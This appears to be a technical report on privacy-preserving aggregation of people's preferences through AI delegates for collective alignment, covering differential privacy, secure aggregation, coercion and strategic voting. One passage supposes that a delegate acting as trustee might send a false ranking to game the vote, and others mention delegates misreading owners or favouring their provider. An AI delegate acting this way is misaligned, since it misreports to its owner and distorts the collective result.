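# Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Individual Preferences for Collective AI Alignment

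## The proposal and what it would have to achieve

Collective AI alignment is the attempt to let a broad public, not only an AI company's staff, decide how a shared AI model should behave. Many of the relevant views are private. People ask AI models about religion, sex, politics and death, and anyone who wants a say in the answers has to tell somebody their views. One proposal would use a personal AI agent, called a delegate, as an intermediary that learns what its owner values and sends out reports on the owner's behalf. A computation would combine the reports of many delegates, and the result would either train the shared model or set a written policy for it.

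Using delegates this way could expose the people they represent, and there are three other risks. Participants could lie, or pose as many people at once, to pull the result their way (manipulation). An employer or a relative could dictate what an owner's delegate reports and demand proof (coercion). A delegate could also get its owner's views wrong, which even perfect secrecy would not prevent.

### One owner, one question

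Suppose an owner is a hospice nurse with a view on how an AI assistant should answer a user who asks about assisted dying. The nurse thinks the assistant should explain the law where the user lives, watch for signs that the user is in crisis, and offer no moral judgment.

Her delegate first has to find this out, most simply by interviewing her. Low and Duys built Habermolt, a public platform where delegates conduct such interviews. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, they warn that the choice of questions already biases the answers. The nurse may lean one way if asked about patients in pain and the other way if asked about old people who feel they are a burden.

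The delegate then writes what it has learned into a stored memory, a plain-language file on what the nurse believes about this subject and many others. This file is probably the most sensitive object in the chain. It is kept wherever the delegate runs, which could be her phone or a company's servers.

Next, suppose the developer of the shared model sends every delegate four candidate answers, A to D, and asks for a ranking. The nurse's delegate consults its memory and sends back C, A, D, B. That ranking is her report, and it contains six pairwise comparisons (C over A, C over D, and so on). Records of which answers people prefer are called preference data. A report could also be a yes-or-no vote or a piece of text. Text carries more information but also reveals more about its author. For example, a sentence that begins "I have sat with patients who asked me" greatly narrows down who could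 have written it.

The aggregator, meaning whatever party or system combines the reports, now has to make one result out of thousands of them. In the usual method of training on human feedback, it pools all the comparisons and fits a reward model to them, a model that gives every answer a score $r$. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, puts the chance that a person prefers C to A at

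$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_C-r_A)}}$$

If 70% of the comparisons favour C, the fit places C about 0.85 points above A. The developer then fine-tunes the shared model so that its answers score highly. The only effect of the 30% who preferred A is to make the gap between the two scores somewhat smaller. Nobody writes down a rule for reconciling the two groups. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes how fitting the reward model to the data reconciles them, once, before fine-tuning starts.

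Alternatively, the aggregator produces a written policy, such as one saying that when a user asks about assisted dying, the model should state the local law, respond to signs of crisis, and give no verdict. The developer can train the model on this policy or add it to the model's written rules.

### Tuning a model and settling a policy

Collective fine-tuning uses the reports as training data. The delegates answer many small questions and don't need to communicate with one another. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes three ways to combine people's preferences: pool everyone's raw answers and fit one model; learn a model of each person and let those models vote, which researchers call virtual democracy; or learn a model of each person and merge the models directly. Using delegates is closest to virtual democracy. The choice matters for privacy because a model of a person could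 reveal most of their opinions, rather than the single opinion revealed by a vote.

In collective deliberation, the delegates exchange arguments, propose statements and rank them until one statement wins. This suits questions on which people need to hear reasons, and it produces a text that anyone can read and dispute. Deliberation is harder to keep private than adding up numbers, because delegates have to read an argument to reply to it, while an aggregator can add numbers without seeing them.

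Both uses come fairly late in the development of an AI system. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) review earlier decisions the public might have a view on, such as whether to build the system at all, what data it learns from and what its training rewards. They note that a small number of people now make most of the consequential ones. In the nurse's case, too, somebody else chose the question and wrote the four answers.

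### How the public has had a say so far

In the best-known experiments, people have answered for themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes one from 2023, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to contribute 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the organisers kept only statements that passed a threshold of agreement in both. They turned these into a constitution, Anthropic's term for a list of principles used to train a model. They then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and users found them equally helpful and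 harmless, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions.

The organisers used a good deal of judgment in producing that list. They recruited only people with some familiarity with AI. Moderation left 275 statements, and the team then merged similar ones, partly because Anthropic's own constitution had only 58 principles. They also reworded "The AI should not do X" as "Choose the response that is more X". Anthropic disclosed all this and was unsure about the merging, since keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on the experiment, presents the procedure as a general method, but public voting does not appear to have become routine at the company. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits individual authors, several Claude models and "many other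 contributors", and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. A newer survey by Anthropic (2026) reached nearly 52,000 Americans, but it asked about their hopes and fears for AI rather than asking them to write rules.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposed changes, deferred some and rejected others. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

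In that study, a researcher who read the participants' responses inferred that they wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated procedure, in which a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, missed this preference. This matters for the nurse because a private system in which nobody may read the reasons could easily miss it too.

The participants in OpenAI's study also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later turned these ratings into a public data set covering 986 prompts. It scores an answer by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, so at equal average ratings a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as a criterion with one. The full data set preserves contradictions. For example,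 on polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but its makers concede that it often reflects the dominant views. In a follow-up with 982 people, the higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% for guessing. It matched the crowd's averaged ranking about 75% of the time. Individual preferences were thus harder to predict than averages, which is a difficulty for delegates because they have to predict individual preferences.

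OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. So public input can change a model or its rules. But in all these exercises the organisers could read each participant's answers, and both companies later published data from the participants.

### Who wants delegates, and why

A thousand people answering twenty questions each provide little information for aligning a model used all over the world. Repeating the exercise is also hard. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, which covers an earlier round of experiments, advises running a collective process often enough to detect changes in people's views. It also reports that the participants some teams recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI. In principle, delegates would let far more people answer far more questions.

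*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces the idea to César Hidalgo, who proposed "augmented democracy" for parliamentary votes in 2018, before today's language models existed. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo argues that direct democracy fails because people lack time and attention, and that better websites will not help. He points to Madrid, where residents could decide on some 30 million euros of public investment, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. His remedy is a "digital twin" that predicts how its owner would vote on a bill. It would learn from questionnaires, the owner's corrections and, if the owner agreed, reading habits and purchases. The data would stay in a store under the owner's control, only the owner would see the individual predictions, and the public would see totals. Hidalgo wanted only unofficial, non-binding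 experiments. His plan has the outline of a privacy design, but somebody still has to add up the predictions.

Schneier on Security's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023) described a hypothetical pocket device that continually votes on its owner's behalf, and called the privacy concerns "considerable". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and democracy, makes a fuller case. Ballot measures today offer only a yes or a no, so a popular idea can fail because of its wording. A proxy could respond to a long menu of options and consult its owner whenever it was unsure. The excerpt also warns that the proxy could misread its owner, lean towards the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. The most serious concern it raises is that people form political preferences by arguing about them. If the nurse has never had to defend her view of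 assisted dying, she may have no settled view for a proxy to report.

The Collective Intelligence Project wants "representative agents" for a different reason. It expects millions of AI agents to act for people, with small misunderstandings compounding as the agents interact, and it wants a standing model of each person to guide the other agents. This representative agent should ensure that others act in the person's best interest, and its choices should be indistinguishable from the person's own. These two jobs can conflict, because a trustee judges what would serve the person best, while a mirror repeats what the person would say. If the nurse's delegate reads new research on pressure within families and changes her vote, it has acted as a good trustee but no longer mirrors her. The organisation's first tests give a model a demographic profile and compare its predictions with survey answers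 from that group, so they will not settle how well a delegate does either job for an individual.

Another question is whose interests the agent serves. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) is mainly about markets and the power of large platforms, and hardly about voting. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect the default agent to serve the company that runs it, and they argue for "agent advocates" that the user controls. They concede that making an agent loyal to its user is a problem "far from solved".

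### Who could learn what the nurse thinks

The delegate's provider is in the best position to learn about the owner. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to know their users "like a close friend", and a provider that hosts the delegate can hold both the interview and the memory. Running the delegate on the owner's device or in an encrypted private cloud would help, though in 2025 they thought capable agents would remain too demanding for personal devices for some time. Encrypting the report later does not protect the owner from a provider that has already read the memory.

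The aggregator sees the reports, unless some technique prevents it. Other participants see whatever the delegates say to one another in a deliberation. Readers of the published result can also learn about individual preferences, even from totals. If a hospital's tally is 412 to 388 on Monday and 413 to 388 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that only the nurse joined in between can work out her vote.

The last party is someone who pressures the nurse, such as a manager at the hospice or a devout parent. This case differs from the others because the nurse may cooperate, out of fear or for money. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains why ordinary ballot secrecy fails here. In a simple encrypted system, voters can prove how they voted by revealing the random numbers used to encrypt their ballots. A delegate adds another weakness because its memory is a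 readable record of how its owner would vote, and someone applying pressure can ask to see it on the nurse's phone.

### Six requirements

A system that dealt with all of these parties, and with dishonest participants and unfaithful delegates as well, would have to meet six requirements:

1. Secrecy from the aggregator: whoever combines the reports cannot read any single one.
2. A result that does not expose individuals: nobody can work back from the published total, text or tuned model to one person's values.
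3. One person, one voice: nobody gains weight by running fifty delegates.
4. Checkable counting: owners and outsiders can confirm that the result includes every valid report, unaltered.
5. Resistance to coercion: an owner can escape the control of someone who gives orders, and cannot prove to that person what the delegate reported.
6. Fidelity: the delegate's reports match what the owner would have said.

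Some of these requirements make others harder to meet. The nurse should be able to check that the system counted her report, but she must not be able to show anyone else what it was. To exclude duplicates, the system must tell people apart, which is awkward when nobody may link a person to a report. And the more thoroughly a system hides reports, the harder it is for anyone except the owner to notice that a delegate is getting them wrong.

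Three existing technologies meet some of the requirements on the list, but none of them addresses fidelity. With local differential privacy, each device adds random noise to its report before sending it, so a single report reveals little about its owner. The noise largely averages out across many reports. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result, such as a sum, without showing one another their inputs. Electronic voting systems encrypt ballots and can publish evidence that lets voters and observers check the count.

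No published system appears to meet all six requirements as of December 2026, though the relevant work is spread across several fields and a candidate could have been missed. The closest systems fall short in different ways. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025) describes voting by phone in which the talliers decrypt only the sum, and only if enough of them cooperate. It involves no AI delegates and lists perfect coercion resistance as an open challenge. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) covers both human and AI delegates, but makes its count fully auditable by giving up ballot secrecy once the votes are revealed. *AgentCrypt* (2025) encrypts what AI agents pass to one another for tasks such as credit checks, but does not cover voting. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) tunes models on survey answers under differential privacy. It also has no delegates,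 and it notes that its guarantees offer limited practical protection at the weaker settings. Habermolt covers the whole process from interview to result, but Low and Duys acknowledge that one person could submit several agents.

The closest match on paper may be an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to a February 2026 news report from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he proposed that people's personal language models vote for them in the governance of blockchain projects. MPC or secure hardware would protect the private data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would show that a voter is eligible without revealing who they are or how they voted. The report presents this as a guard against coercion and bribery. It would stop an onlooker from reading the nurse's vote, but that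 alone does not stop a voter from proving to someone how they voted. The votes he had in mind also give large token holders extra weight, so people would not have an equal say.

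## Theory: what a noisy report guarantees and what it costs

Suppose the developer of the shared model sends every delegate one yes-or-no question: should the assistant keep its moral opinion of assisted dying to itself? The nurse would answer yes. Under local differential privacy, her delegate randomly sends "no" some of the time, so it doesn't have to trust the aggregator to keep her answer secret. The aggregator can correct the total for such errors without knowing which reports are wrong.

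### The definition

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, give the definition for preference data. Let $R$ be the procedure that turns an owner's true answer into the answer the delegate sends. $R$ satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two true answers $y$ and $y'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[R(y)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(y')\in S]$$

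Whatever report the delegate sends, it would have been nearly as likely to send the same one if its owner had held a different view. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ caps the ratio of the two probabilities. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, and the report carries no information about the owner. It rises to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 148 at ε = 5.

A colleague who is 50:50 about the nurse's view and intercepts her report at ε = 1 can become at most 73% sure of it. One who was already 90% sure can become at most 96% sure. The limit on how far the report can shift a belief holds whatever else the colleague knows about her. It also holds after any later processing of the report, as Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*. A developer can therefore fit a reward model to the noisy reports, and use it to fine-tune the shared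 model, without any further loss of privacy for the nurse.

There is less agreement on how small ε should be. Near and Darais (2023) describe a rough consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, in their draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for NIST, the US standards agency, which published the final version in 2025. Many deployed systems have used ε values between 1 and 20, where the protection depends heavily on the situation.

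### One vote

The simplest procedure that meets the definition is decades older than the definition. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response for survey questions that people might not want to answer honestly. In the version used for preference data, the delegate reports the truth with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 1 it tells the truth about 73% of the time. A "yes" is then 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, times as likely to come from someone who means yes as from someone who means no, which is exactly the ratio the definition allows. If the nurse's manager confronts her with the report, she can say it was one of the random errors, and the report alone cannot refute her.

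The aggregator knows $p$, so it can work backwards. The yeses it receives are a mixture of true yeses and flipped noes, and solving for the true share gives

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{\text{observed share}-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If 60% of 10,000 delegates have owners in favour, the aggregator should receive about 54.6% yeses at ε = 1, because the flipping pulls every result towards 50%. Subtracting 0.269 and dividing by 0.462 recovers the original 60%.

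Dividing by 0.462 more than doubles the effect of chance on the estimate. If the 10,000 owners are treated as a random sample of a larger public, the standard error (the estimate's typical distance from the truth due to chance) is about 1.1 percentage points with randomised response, compared with about 0.5 without any noise. The aggregator can still be confident that a majority is in favour. The division also magnifies dishonest reports, so a delegate that skips the coin toss can shift the corrected total by about two votes.

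Wu and colleagues express the same loss as a reduction in sample size, where $n$ noisy answers are worth roughly $(2p-1)^2 n$ clean ones. At ε = 1, noisy answers from 10,000 delegates are worth about 2,100 clean ones.

A better way of adding noise would not recover much of the lost accuracy. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) proved in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* that Warner's method is an optimal way to run a survey when even the statistician is not allowed to see the true answers. Wu and colleagues proved a similar result for fine-tuning from a fixed set of comparisons. The shortfall of their tuned model shrinks in proportion to $1/[(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2 n]$, and no method can improve on that rate under the same assumptions.

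### Twenty questions

One vote describes very little of what the nurse values. Suppose the developer wants answers to twenty questions, such as whether to mention hospice care, when to suggest a doctor, and how to treat religious objections.

Each answer leaks a little information, and the leaks accumulate. If the delegate randomises two answers independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the combined ratio can reach $e^{\varepsilon_1}\times e^{\varepsilon_2}=e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$, and the epsilons add. This property, called composition, is why people speak of a privacy budget. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses with an epsilon of 0.1 each, for a total of 1.

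A developer who wants the nurse's total to stay at ε = 1 must therefore allow only 0.05 per question. Her delegate then reports her true answer 51.25% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. If 60% of owners favour a proposal, the aggregator should see 50.25% yeses, a quarter of a point above an even split, while chance alone moves the observed share by half a point. After correction, the standard error on each question is about 20 percentage points. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the 10,000 delegates provide about as much information as six people answering openly. Getting back to an error of 1.1 points on all twenty questions would take about 3.4 million delegates.

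The same problem arises even with short rankings. If the nurse's delegate randomised each of the six comparisons in her ranking separately within a total of 1, the error on each would be about 6 points.

If the developer set ε = 1 for every question, the total would be 20, which allows a worst-case change in odds of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The typical case is also bad. Suppose the nurse's manager wants to know which of two camps she belongs to, and the camps disagree on all twenty questions. At ε = 1 per answer, about fifteen of her twenty noisy reports will match her camp's answers, which typically gives odds of about 10,000 to one in favour of the correct camp. She can still deny any single answer, but the pattern across all twenty reveals her camp. Values are especially exposed to this kind of inference because people's opinions on related questions tend to be correlated.

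Looser versions of differential privacy allow a larger ε per question over a long series of questions, with a tiny probability, δ, that the bound fails. With δ at one in 100,000 and a total ε of 1, a standard conversion offers no gain over simple addition for twenty questions. For a thousand questions, it allows about six times as much ε per question, but noisy answers from 10,000 delegates to each question would still be less informative than a single open answer.

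The estimates are more accurate if each delegate answers only one question, drawn at random from the twenty, and uses its whole privacy budget on it. Each question then gets about 500 reports, and the standard error is about 4.8 points instead of 20. Near and Darais describe a general version of this step, in which the organiser caps the number of records each person contributes. The drawback is that nobody can see which opinions go together in one person. Some versions of the delegate proposal need that information to build models of individuals, which would then be merged or put to a vote.

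### Adding the noise later

Randomised response makes the total noisy because each of the 10,000 delegates adds enough noise to hide one person. In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted party collects the true answers, counts them and adds noise once, to the total. A little noise is enough because one person can change a yes-count by at most one vote. At ε = 1, the standard method draws the noise from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution and shifts the count by about 1.4 votes. Randomised response in the same example shifts it by about 96 votes. That noise grows with the number of participants, while the central noise stays at 1.4 votes whether ten thousand people take part or ten million.

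The difference matters most for the twenty questions. With an ε of 0.05 for each, the central noise rises to about 28 votes per question, or 0.3 percentage points. The table gives the standard error of each estimate, in percentage points, for 10,000 delegates with 60% in favour and a total ε of 1 per owner.

| Method | One question | Twenty questions |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Central noise, added to the totals | 0.5 | 0.6 |
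| Local noise, every delegate answers everything | 1.1 | 20 |
| Local noise, each delegate answers one question | 1.1 | 4.8 |

So a rich set of answers is feasible if somebody trustworthy holds the raw data, but that is a demanding condition. The curator must not look at the raw data, share it, or ever get hacked. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* points out that distrust of whoever collects the data is often the reason for using differential privacy. It would be the reason here too, since the natural curator is an AI company that also sells products to the people whose values it is collecting.

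Two techniques sit between these extremes. In the shuffle model, each device adds a small amount of noise to its answer, encrypts the result and sends it to an intermediate server, the shuffler. The shuffler mixes up the messages and passes them on without names, which *RAIN* (2026) describes as breaking the link between users and their messages. The other participants' random answers then help hide each person's vote. If every delegate replaced its answer with a coin toss one time in twenty, a batch of 10,000 would contain about 500 coin tosses, whose total would typically vary by about 11 votes either way. That is enough to obscure one person's vote in an anonymous batch, though the same report with the nurse's name on it would have an ε of about 3.7. The owner still has to trust that the shuffler and the aggregator don't collude.

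With secure aggregation, the aggregator never receives individual reports, even anonymous ones. Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Distributed HDMM*. The server specifies the statistics to compute, and each device computes its own contribution. The device then adds a small share of the total noise, far too little to hide its answer alone, and enters the result into a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum. Together, the shares add up to about the noise a trusted curator would add. In simulations with thousands of devices, using US census data and a similar data set, the system finished in under a minute. Its accuracy was close to that of central differential privacy and much better than that of the local and shuffled alternatives.

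The individual inputs stay secret even if the server is malicious and colludes with some participants, as long as most participants are honest. But a malicious server can announce any result. Sedimo and colleagues accept this, arguing that a company collecting statistics for its own business wants the right answer. That argument is weaker for a vote on how a company's model should behave, because the company may well prefer one outcome. An accurate count is therefore compatible with keeping inputs secret from the aggregator, but participants would still need another way to check the count.

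### One answer or a whole person

An ε means little until one knows what it covers, which computer scientists call the privacy unit. In the example, "ε = 1" could apply to each of the nurse's twenty answers or to all twenty together, and she would have far less protection in the first case. Near and Darais consider the privacy unit in many ways more important than ε itself. In their example of taxi records, a guarantee for each trip hides any one journey, but an observer may still work out where a regular passenger lives.

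A limit that resets each day has a similar weakness, since it protects what a person does on one day but not what they do every day. This makes it a poor fit for an owner's values. The nurse's view of assisted dying will probably be the same next week, and if a delegate reports it every week with new noise and a new budget, an observer can average the noise away.

Even specialists can misunderstand the privacy unit. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experts for *We Need a Standard* and found agreement that organisations must disclose both ε and the privacy unit. They describe how a confusing statement about the unit led researchers to think a data release was less private than its makers claimed, until the makers clarified the statement.

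Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) worked out what whole-person protection costs when the reports train a reward model. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, each of $n$ people contributes $m$ comparisons, and the model scores answers by weighing $d$ known features. To protect a whole person with randomised response, each comparison gets only ε/$m$ of the budget. Zhang and colleagues show that for large $m$ the guaranteed limit on the error in the learned weights is proportional to

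$$\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}$$

This bound grows with the square root of $m$, so going from one comparison per person to a hundred makes it about ten times worse, even though more data from each person normally makes a model better. It grows more slowly than the error on separate questions in the earlier example because all the comparisons inform one model. For protecting single answers, by contrast, randomised response is close to the best possible.

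They also derive a lower bound that no whole-person method can beat, and it falls as $m$ grows. Their own method comes closer to this bound. It computes how each person's comparisons would change the model, averages those changes for each person, discards outliers and adds noise during training. The averages vary less between people than single comparisons do, so hiding any one person takes less noise.

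However, the method does not randomise the comparisons themselves, so whoever runs the training must be trusted with them unless cryptography replaces that party. The result is therefore a problem mainly for delegates that add all the noise themselves. Zhang and colleagues also treat the questions and candidate answers as public and protect only the choice between them. If a developer sent questions about assisted dying only to people it believed to work in hospices, the list of recipients would already reveal something about the nurse.

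### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy compares what happens if the nurse takes part with what happens if she does not, so it does not cover harm that would reach her either way. Karmitsa and colleagues repeat the standard example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study links smoking to disease, as it would whether or not he was in the study. Similarly, if a published result showed that nine in ten hospice nurses in one region wanted the assistant to stay neutral, her manager could guess her view with some confidence even if she had never installed a delegate. No technique can entirely prevent such inferences while still allowing anyone to learn about groups. An organiser can choose not to publish breakdowns for small, recognisable groups, but that is a policy decision outside the mathematical guarantee.

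Free text is a harder problem for the method itself, because randomised response needs a fixed list of possible answers and becomes less accurate as the list grows. The usual extension to $k$ options reports the true answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+k-1)$. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so at ε = 1 a delegate that randomises the whole ranking at once sends the true one about 11% of the time. With a thousand candidate sentences, it would send the true one about 0.3% of the time, and the nurse's delegate could write a practically unlimited number of paragraphs about her reasons.

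Near and Darais add that with text it is often unclear whose data needs protecting. If the delegate writes about a patient who asked the nurse for help to die, the passage concerns the patient at least as much as the nurse, and a guarantee for the nurse's data does not obviously cover the patient. They note that researchers have worked on disguising the author of a text. Still, this theory is much less useful for deliberation than for voting.

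Noise also makes small groups hard to detect. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 owners belong to a small church and want the assistant to mention its teaching when the subject comes up. With local noise of about 96 votes, the aggregator's estimate of their number could easily be zero or below. A view would need roughly 200 supporters before it stood out clearly from the noise.

Central noise does far less damage here, but it can still obscure very small groups. In one Massachusetts census district that Near and Darais examined, the margin of error at ε = 1 was larger than the number of American Indian residents. They also trained differentially private classifiers on census data, and at every ε they tried, the classifiers were more accurate for the majority race than for everyone else. An average error for the whole population will not reveal this problem, which is serious because a main purpose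 of collective alignment is to hear from people whom a company's staff would overlook.

These guarantees protect only the report, and the delegate holds much more information than it reports. NIST states that differential privacy offers no protection if someone hacks the server holding the raw data. The local form avoids this problem only if the raw data stay with their owner. If a company hosts the nurse's delegate, the company's software also tosses the coin, so she has to trust the company as fully as she would a central curator, even though the public result still has all the noise of the local form.

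## Theory: strategic answers, fake participants and noise

The aggregator can correct for random errors because it knows how often they occur, but it cannot do the same for false reports that owners send on purpose, sometimes with good reason.

### When honesty loses

Suppose only three owners rank the four answers about assisted dying, and the aggregator uses the Borda count. An owner's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. The nurse's honest ranking is C, A, D, B. The other two owners rank the answers A, C, B, D and A, C, D, B. Answer A wins with 8 points, and C comes second with 7.

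Now suppose the nurse's delegate reports C, D, B, A instead. Answer A loses the two points she would have given it, and C wins by 7 to 6. She gets her favourite answer by falsely ranking her second choice last, even though two of the three owners prefer A to C.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in the 1970s, and Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, give a compact statement of their theorem. It covers every voting rule that meets four conditions:

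- there are at least three options;
- every option wins under some combination of votes;
- the votes alone determine the winner, with no element of chance;
- no single voter always gets their way.

If voters may hold any ranking of the options, every such rule has some situation in which a voter does better by misreporting. Researchers call a rule strategy-proof if it has no such situations.

The theorem doesn't show that these situations are common or easy to recognise. In the example, the nurse's delegate had to know how the other two would vote. A system that hides reports makes this harder to find out, though the delegate could still guess. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite experiments in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections on limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit,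 while instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round, was comparatively hard.

A delegate could attempt this on every question with no effort from its owner. A delegate in the mirroring role should never do so, but one in the trustee role might conclude that a false ranking serves the nurse best. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 small elections to test whether language models vote this way, but their paper reports no model results. It does show that lying well takes some skill, since a random ballot improved on the honest one 22% of the time in the 300 elections where a false ballot could help.

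The Borda count also resembles current practice, because an answer's Borda score is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, and developers fit reward models to pairwise comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning*, a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues, showed that the standard method implicitly applies a Borda count when people's preferences differ in ways that aren't recorded in the model's input. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the people supplying comparisons can therefore gain by misreporting. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, says the match with one common training method is exact only under certain conditions, for instance if the developer shows all kinds of answer equally often.

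The theorem has exceptions. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. With three or more, the standard exception applies when the options lie on a line. Suppose the owners must decide how strongly the assistant should steer users towards a doctor, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each owner has one favourite setting and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The nurse favours 2, and the other two favour 5 and 9. If the aggregator takes the average, the result is 5.3, and the nurse can pull it down to 4.7 by claiming to want 0. If it takes the median, the result is 5 whether she says 2 or 0. She could change the median only by claiming a number above 5, which would move it further from 2.

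Hervé Moulin published the classic analysis of such rules in 1980. However, much of what people value can't be placed along a single line. The nurse's view of assisted dying has three parts (state the law, watch for a crisis, give no verdict), and another owner could agree with any two of them and reject the third.

### What strategy-proof fine-tuning costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what happens when people misreport their comparisons to steer a tuned model. In one of their examples, two people judge answers on two features. Suppose one is the nurse, who cares only about how well an answer explains the law, and the other is another owner, who cares only about how well it covers religious teaching. Answer A scores 0.5 on each feature. Answer C scores 0.75 on the law and 0 on religion. A method that maximises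 the owners' total satisfaction picks A. If the nurse's delegate pretends that she dislikes religious teaching as strongly as the other owner wants it, their views on religious teaching cancel out and the method picks C. Her satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other owner's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, a single dishonest person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Preventing such manipulation entirely can be just as bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with $n$ people, any fully strategy-proof method achieves at most $1/n$ of the best possible total satisfaction in the worst case. Such a method has to behave like a dictatorship or a choice between two fixed answers, and some groups would do terribly under either. With 10,000 owners, it can guarantee at most one ten-thousandth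 of the best possible total, which is too little to be useful, though typical cases may be much better.

They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategy-proof. It fits a separate reward model to each person's comparisons and takes the median of the weights, feature by feature, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. With $m$ comparisons from each of $n$ people and $d$ features, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the shortfall in the owners' average satisfaction is at most

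$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}+n\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

The first term falls as the number of owners grows, but the second rises. If the number of owners doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term steady. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust the model's average behaviour on each feature independently of the others.

This method is hard to combine with local privacy because it needs a usable model of every individual, which local noise is meant to prevent anyone from building. If the nurse's delegate spreads a total ε of 1 over twenty answers, all twenty together are worth about an eightieth of one open answer by Wu and colleagues' formula from the previous section. So somebody would have to hold the comparisons without noise, or a cryptographic system would have to fit the models.

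Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of learning preferences and ask which rules would remove the incentive to lie if everyone's reports were precise. One family of rules settles each question by its own two-way vote. One of these rules, random dictatorship, draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses chance. The developer doesn't have to hand the model over to anyone. If 60% of owners favour the neutral answer, a single model that gives it 60% of the time has the same effect on average. Such a rule needs only the share of owners on each side of each question, which secure aggregation could in principle supply without revealing any individual's answers.

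The rule ignores how strongly people feel. If 9,900 owners mildly prefer one kind of answer and it deeply distresses the other 100, the majority still gets its way 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from ignoring strength of feeling has no limit. On four real data sets, including 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers, they found that the rule lost only a limited share of the achievable satisfaction. But some people in the chatbot data were worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

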